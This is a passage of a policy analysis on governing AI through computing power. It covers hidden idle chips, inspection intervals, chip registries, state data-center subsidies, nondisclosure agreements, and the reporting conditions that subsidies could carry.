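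The plan's weakness is that evaluators can only join companies that governments know about. Amodei concedes that one defecting company could put the public at risk. To restrain China, the plan relies on limiting compute through export controls and blocks on remote access, so it has the same gaps as those measures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a US slowdown would restrain China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less capable.

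Some plans would still ration compute directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its chip-hours, sort them by purpose, and publish the shares about every two weeks after an outside audit. One category is idle compute, which covers spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in service. In a hypothetical example from their summary of the proposal, research to improve capabilities falls from 64% of compute to 19% and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the idle share stays at 7%. Anthropic has published its compute allocation once, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

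A company that reported 7% of its chips as idle could be hiding a large training run. If it had a million H100s and secretly trained on the 70,000 "idle" ones, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one two-week reporting period. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That error would be small enough to verify that a company had cut its research by two-thirds, but too large to enforce a ban on runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, since 6% of the company's chips, or 60,000 H100s, could complete such a run in two and a half days.

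### Idle chips as reserve capacity

An international limit has to cover idle chips as well as those in use, because their owners could put them to work at any time. An owner can account for a busy chip with customers' bills, logs and finished work, but an idle chip has no such record, so inspectors also have to verify that it isn't being used.

How often they must check depends on how quickly the reserve could break the limit:

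time = limit ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved).

The table applies this to H100s in a single cluster running at 40% of a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Idle H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP (SB 53 threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 14 days | 145 days |
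| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days |

Inspections every three months would be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ at a site with a thousand idle chips, but not at one with ten thousand. Under the treaty's limit, even the smaller site would need a check every two weeks or a meter that inspectors could read remotely. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with stored uranium and plutonium, and they time their checks by how fast a country could turn the material into a weapon.

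A completely idle site is the easiest kind to check. Ten thousand working H100s draw about 12.5 megawatts, so a meter reading near zero shows that they are off. Inspectors could also seal the racks or remove the cables that link them. A partly idle site is much harder to check because it already draws power. If its chips are busy 30% of the time, the owner could explain a rise to 60% by saying new customers had arrived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

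A glut makes this problem worse because a government that wanted a secret reserve of chips could describe it as a failed investment. Thousands of unused chips would attract questions in the main American rental markets, where little space is vacant, but another half-empty centre is unremarkable where most local centres are already like that. Rack counts like those Chinese officials collect would not expose the reserve.

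An owner could also divert busy chips to training by evicting customers, but the customers would notice and the owner would lose the revenue. Diverting idle chips costs little more than electricity and disturbs nobody. Dean and Larsen's plan reduces the risk by moving chips from research to serving customers, where more people would notice if they stopped. A simple pause on training would increase the risk by leaving more chips idle.

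A more ambitious remedy is to build the limit into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie in which up to 10,000 small security blocks would each let the chip work only while a usage allowance lasted. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100. A chip without an allowance would pose no threat wherever it was stored, unless someone defeated the lock. No working prototype exists. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for them to spread widely. The mechanisms would not cover the chips now idle in Chinese centres unless the owners replaced those chips.

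The idle capacity in those centres is too small and too scattered to support a rival to the leading companies, and it would matter little to a limit meant only to stop the very largest training runs. It matters a great deal for a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, since a single centre with a thousand Ascend 910Bs could exceed that within about three months. Old chips also lose their market value much faster than their usefulness for breaking a limit, because a chip that nobody wants to rent can still perform nearly as many operations as when it was new.

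### Does scattering defeat compute governance?

| Proposal | What it relies on most | Effect of idle chips | Effect of scattered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Honest training records | None | Small for known developers, large for hidden ones |
| Registration and inspection | Finding clusters | Less heat and power use to detect | Large, especially if the limit is low |
| Export controls | Few chip makers | A small cushion for the buyer | Small |
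| Location checks | Contact with each chip | Silent chips give cover to smuggled ones | Almost none |
| Customer checks | Few sellers who share information | Sellers have reason to accept anyone | Large |
| Amodei's rules for frontier companies | Access to known companies | Small | Small, unless the developer is unknown |
| International limits | A full count of chips and their uses | Large | Large |

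Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects governing AI through computing power as unrealistic. *It's just distributed computing* (2025) argues that AI is a varied set of applications, not a single technology, and that these applications run on a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. A government would need to control all four to govern AI as such. Mueller would regulate particular uses instead.

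Mueller's argument is strong against a treaty that has to find every group of 16 chips. Such a treaty would need inspectors in ordinary offices and small businesses, and it would still miss some clusters. The argument is weaker against rules for a few chip factories or companies, because these don't require control of computing in general. Regulating uses could also miss some of the dangers that worry Amodei, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it, because these can arise before anyone outside the company has used the model.

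Kryś and colleagues expect governments to lose some of their ability to shut a model down, in addition to losing detectability, because a network of volunteers with no central operator could not be switched off from one place. The pooled runs described earlier were not yet that decentralised. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful.

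Defenders of compute governance argue that it can work because few companies make advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms, evasion and small but dangerous models all limit what compute rules can do. But an international chip registry, one of the mechanisms they discuss, could record chips at the factory, so regulators would not have to search for scattered sites.

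If annual sales of AI compute keep growing 2.5-fold each year, chips sold over the next two years will make up about 84% of all the AI compute ever sold, so a registry of new chips that started now would soon cover most of the world's AI compute. That would be enough for export controls, which aim to keep one country's total below another's. But an international limit needs a more complete count, and the unregistered 16% would include every chip now idle.

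## Could subsidies be used to make computing power easier to track?

A government that gives a data center money or a tax break can ask for information in return. A list of subsidised sites, including who owns them and what chips they use, would help anyone trying to oversee AI through computing power. In the United States, however, competition for projects has more often led officials to promise companies secrecy.

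### What the states don't publish

Good Jobs First, a watchdog group critical of business subsidies, found in April 2026 that 14 states do not publish how much their data center tax breaks cost them. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists the states and reports the group's view that most of these omissions violate the accounting standards for state and local governments.

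An earlier study by the same group found that only 11 of 36 states named the companies that benefit, according to Hardy's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds*. Indiana is the only state on both lists, because it names the companies but doesn't report the lost revenue. In Virginia, by contrast, auditors publish the total, but the public cannot see how much each company gets or what it provides in return, as a Good Jobs First analyst complained in The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says*.

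The names of subsidy recipients are more useful for tracking chips than the total value of subsidies. A state's subsidy total can give a rough idea of how much equipment its data centers are buying, as it did for Texas, but it doesn't show who owns the equipment. Even published names may not help much, because developers often apply through subsidiaries or use code names for their projects.

Published totals can also be hard to interpret. Washington State names its recipients, and its two exemptions, one of which lawmakers ended in 2026, together cost it about $75 million a year. But Front and Centered, an environmental justice group, counted almost $200 million of data center tax breaks reported in 2025. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the governor's office did not answer a question about the gap. Georgia recently raised its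 forecast of its exemption's cost in fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to a later Good Jobs First report quoted by AutoInformed.

### Nondisclosure agreements

Many local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, promising a developer not to tell the public about a project. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development*. In Wisconsin, the agreements covered four of seven major projects, and some officials knew about proposals more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

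A resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, complained that the city and the developer had known about a data center for over two years, while residents heard of it only four months before the city approved it. In Hermantown, also in Minnesota, the public learned about a huge Google project only through a public records request, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives.

Companies have ordinary reasons for secrecy. A landowner who knows that Google is the buyer will ask for more money, and a rival could learn where Google plans to expand. But secrecy also gives the company an advantage in the kind of auction that Slattery describes, because the company knows every town's offer, and a town that has promised silence cannot easily check what the company tells it about the others.

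Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bans on these agreements in 2026, but by late August only Delaware's had cleared a legislature, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Business groups opposed the bans. Delaware's bill passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3 (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). It covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, but only for data centers that can use 100 megawatts or more, according to its official summary (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 312*, 2026). Since 100 megawatts can power about 80,000 H100 chips, an agreement about a site with 20,000 would remain legal.

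Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, acted without the legislature. His *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) has barred state agencies under his control from signing nondisclosure agreements on data center development since 18 August. The order leaves existing agreements in force and does not bind towns or counties. In October, a bill that would also cover local governments was awaiting a vote in the state Senate, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026).

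Washington's ban on nondisclosure agreements with public agencies is still a proposal. Governor Bob Ferguson announced a plan for data center rules on 30 November 2026, and by early December the ban was among the measures under discussion, but the bill was unfinished. A similar bill failed in the state Senate earlier that year after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, Sundberg reports. Wisconsin's proposed ban, which made an exception for trade secrets, failed in March, according to BillTrack50.

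Banning these agreements would let officials say what they know, but it would not require a developer to tell them anything. A mayor may know a site's acreage and power demand but not what chips it will hold or who will rent them.

### What a subsidy could ask for

Existing proposals mostly aim to help taxpayers judge whether a subsidy is worthwhile. Good Jobs First wants states to publish each recipient's name, how much it received and whether it met its targets for jobs and investment. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* proposes making the studies behind an incentive public at least 90 days before approval.

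An official overseeing AI would need other information. A subsidy could carry the five conditions below, and the last column shows where something similar already exists. Most of those examples are general duties or private contracts rather than subsidy conditions.

| Possible condition | What an overseer would learn | What would stay hidden | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner and its parent company | Whom to ask for records, and which sites belong together | Who uses the chips | Pennsylvania's yearly energy report |
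| Report the type and number of chips | The most computation the site could perform | Whether the chips are running | Shanghai's rule for suppliers to China's compute network |
| Report peak power and monthly energy use | Whether the chip count is plausible, and roughly how busy the site is | What the chips compute | Pennsylvania's yearly energy report |
| Name the main tenants | Which AI developers use the site | Sublets and short rentals | Pennsylvania's yearly energy report, for a user of half the site or more |
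| Give notice before selling chips | The first buyer and the destination | Later sales | Lenders' control over chips that secure a loan |

Chip counts and electricity use are more informative together than apart. Suppose the owner of a subsidised site declares 5,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about 29 days with 8-bit arithmetic, or about 58 days with 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed. An overseer would therefore know how often to check. Running constantly, the chips would use about 4,500 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, before cooling. If the owner reported using only 2,000, many of the chips were probably idle, while 9,000 would mean the site probably held more equipment than declared.

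Energy figures are much less useful without a chip count. A site using 25 megawatts might hold about 20,000 H100s, or about 17,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which together would have less than two-thirds of the H100s' computing power.

Requiring notice of resales would fill the largest gap in existing records, because chips are hardest to trace after a failed owner sells them in small lots. It would also be the hardest condition to enforce, since a subsidy agreement does not bind people who later buy chips from the company that signed it. A state could demand its money back from an owner that sold chips without notice, but in Texas the tax saved on a $32,000 chip is only $2,000, and a buyer who wanted to stay hidden could offer the owner more than that.

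### Conditions that governments already impose

Virginia already signs an agreement with each company that uses its exemption. A company that falls short of the required investment or jobs must repay the value of the tax break. The state could therefore require companies to report their chip counts just by adding a clause. It would also have to check those counts, and states don't always check their existing conditions, as the small number of audits in Texas shows.

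Pennsylvania went further in August. New applicants for its sales tax exemption must now meet Governor Shapiro's development standards, which cover power supply, jobs, the environment and openness with the community. Developers must notify affected governments, hold public meetings, and give details such as the campus's size and electricity demand (Meyer, 2026, *What Shapiro’s new data center order does*). Shapiro had asked the legislature to attach these conditions to the exemption, and when it didn't, he ordered the state's revenue department to do so.

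The order also requires a public map of all proposed data centers known to the state's environmental or revenue department. Such a map could help separate serious projects from rumours. Pennsylvania reportedly has more than 100 proposed data centers, but by August the environmental department had received permit applications for only 20.

Data center operators must file the state's yearly energy report whether or not they receive a subsidy. From July 2027, they must report their monthly energy use for the previous calendar year, their peak demand, and the parent company of the site's operator or of a user that takes at least half its capacity. They do not have to report their chips. A two-week training run in January 2027 would not appear until July 2028, too late to stop it, and only as part of January's total.

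Governments that pay for computing itself are better placed to ask about chips. India subsidises the rental of GPUs from approved suppliers, so officials need to know what each supplier offers. Japan's grants help cloud companies buy specific equipment. Europe's AI factories use public supercomputers, whose owners already know what chips they contain. State sales tax exemptions in America could provide similar detail, because every tax-free purchase should leave an invoice that a state auditor can ask to see.

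China's power discount shows that a government can tie a subsidy to the type of chip. A data center can get up to half off its electricity if it uses Chinese chips, so someone has to check which chips it has. We have less evidence that the discount changes what owners buy. A chip drawing 1.25 kilowatts uses about 4,400 yuan of electricity a year at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Halving that saves 2,200 yuan, while an H100 could earn 112,500 yuan in a year even at the low rents of early 2025. That saving might decide a close choice, but it would not persuade many developers to rewrite their software. Export controls were also pushing owners towards Chinese chips, so the discount's effect is harder to isolate.

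AEP Ohio's minimum charge is better evidence that conditions change behaviour, because requests for power fell by more than half after it began. A duty to count chips should drive away fewer projects than that charge, which was expensive for developers, because counting would cost an honest owner very little.

### Would companies and states accept the conditions?

A state that attaches more conditions to its subsidies than its neighbours do may lose projects. Suppose two states each offer a company a tax break worth $60 million and are otherwise equally attractive. One requires a list of chips and tenants, and the company estimates that providing it would cost $5 million, mostly in lost secrecy. The company will choose the other state unless the first raises its offer by $5 million or drops the condition.

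The failed bills in Washington and Wisconsin show how hard even modest openness rules can be to pass. In North Dakota, an industry representative warned legislators in September 2026 that a transparency bill could "halt or unwind a project" over "a paperwork violation". The bill's sponsor replied that officials face very little consequence for breaking existing open-records rules, News From The States reports. The governor thought it made no sense to punish a company because an official had signed an illegal agreement. That is a fair objection to penalties, but it would not apply to a subsidy that a company receives only after supplying the information.

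Pennsylvania's order suggests that competition between states does not always stop them from setting conditions. Shapiro added conditions while most states still offered exemptions, and public anger about data centers probably made that easier. But few of those conditions threaten a company's commercial secrets the way a requirement to list tenants would.

If a national minimum required every American site above a certain size to report the same facts, no state would lose a project to another by collecting them. Congress probably could not order states to collect the information, but it could require companies to report it directly. In the European Union, the Commission must approve many large national subsidies and could ask for the same details each time. Countries would still compete with each other, and a company unwilling to name its tenants in Virginia might build in Malaysia instead.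 The United States could reduce that risk by attaching similar conditions to export licences for its chips, since companies need the chips more than they need a tax break.

Companies can also decline the money. An American tax exemption saves the owner of a typical data center about 4% of its initial cost, so a company with a strong reason to hide would pay the tax. Japan's grant to Sakura Internet covers about half the price of its GPUs, which gives the government far more influence. A subsidy's conditions could still narrow a search where most companies accept the subsidy. According to The Center Square, about 90% of Virginia's data center industry uses the exemption. An overseer with records for that 90% could concentrate on the rest, although many of those sites may be too small to qualify.

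This approach is generally weak at covering small sites in the United States. Virginia usually requires a minimum investment of $150 million for its exemption, which would buy about 4,800 H100s at mid-2025 prices if none of it went on a building. Smaller sites outside poor areas don't qualify, so the state has no exemption to attach a condition to. Analysts can already find many of the subsidised sites in satellite pictures, so the main gain would be learning what is inside them and who uses it.

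### What happens if the subsidy ends?

States that repeal their exemptions will lose this way of asking for information. Governor Ferguson wants to end Washington's last exemption for new data centers, according to *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026). A condition can also come too late to cover existing deals. Meyer notes that Pennsylvania will not take back exemptions it has already granted, and that 14 existing or planned sites held one when Shapiro signed the order.

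Governments can also use permits and power connections, without a subsidy, to make computing power easier to track. In Pennsylvania, a developer planning a site above 25 megawatts can refuse the governor's standards, but the state will then issue no permits until it has received and reviewed every application. Delaware's governor signed a law in August 2026 that creates a higher electricity rate for the largest data centers and requires them to cut their use during peak demand, according to WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026). A government that can require a data center to use less power can presumably also require its owner to report what the power is used for.

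Since 2024, the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data center owners to report who owns and operates each site, where it is, and how much power and energy it uses. The duty applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s. It covers many sites too small for an American tax exemption, and a company cannot avoid it by declining public money. Where such a law can pass, it is a better tool than a subsidy condition. The case for conditions is strongest where legislators won't regulate data centers but are willing to subsidise them.

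### Who should hold the register?

Even a perfect register would not show what the chips are computing. An owner could report every chip and name every tenant, and still allow a tenant to train a forbidden model. The argument for a register is that most other checks start from a list of sites. An inspector has to know where the chips are before asking to see logs, and a cloud company's customer records are more useful to someone who knows how many chips the company has. A tax department has neither the expertise nor the legal authority to make those checks, so it would have to pass the information to an agency that has both.

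A register that links buildings, chips and tenants would also help a spy or saboteur choose a target, and a government could use it to put pressure on a company whose customers it dislikes. The locations of most large sites are already public, so the added danger comes mainly from the chip counts and tenant names. One answer is to publish the owner, the subsidy and the power use, and let only a few officials see the rest. Exempting small clusters, as Sastry and colleagues recommend for compute governance in general, would protect ordinary businesses and universities.

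These conditions would cover small sites best in China, where local governments and state-owned companies pay for many of the small centres that satellites miss. The operator of a state-owned centre cannot easily refuse a request from the central government, and the national compute network is already meant to collect live information about the centres that join it. That information goes to Chinese officials, so foreign inspectors would see it only if China agreed to share it, and they would still have to check that no centres were missing.
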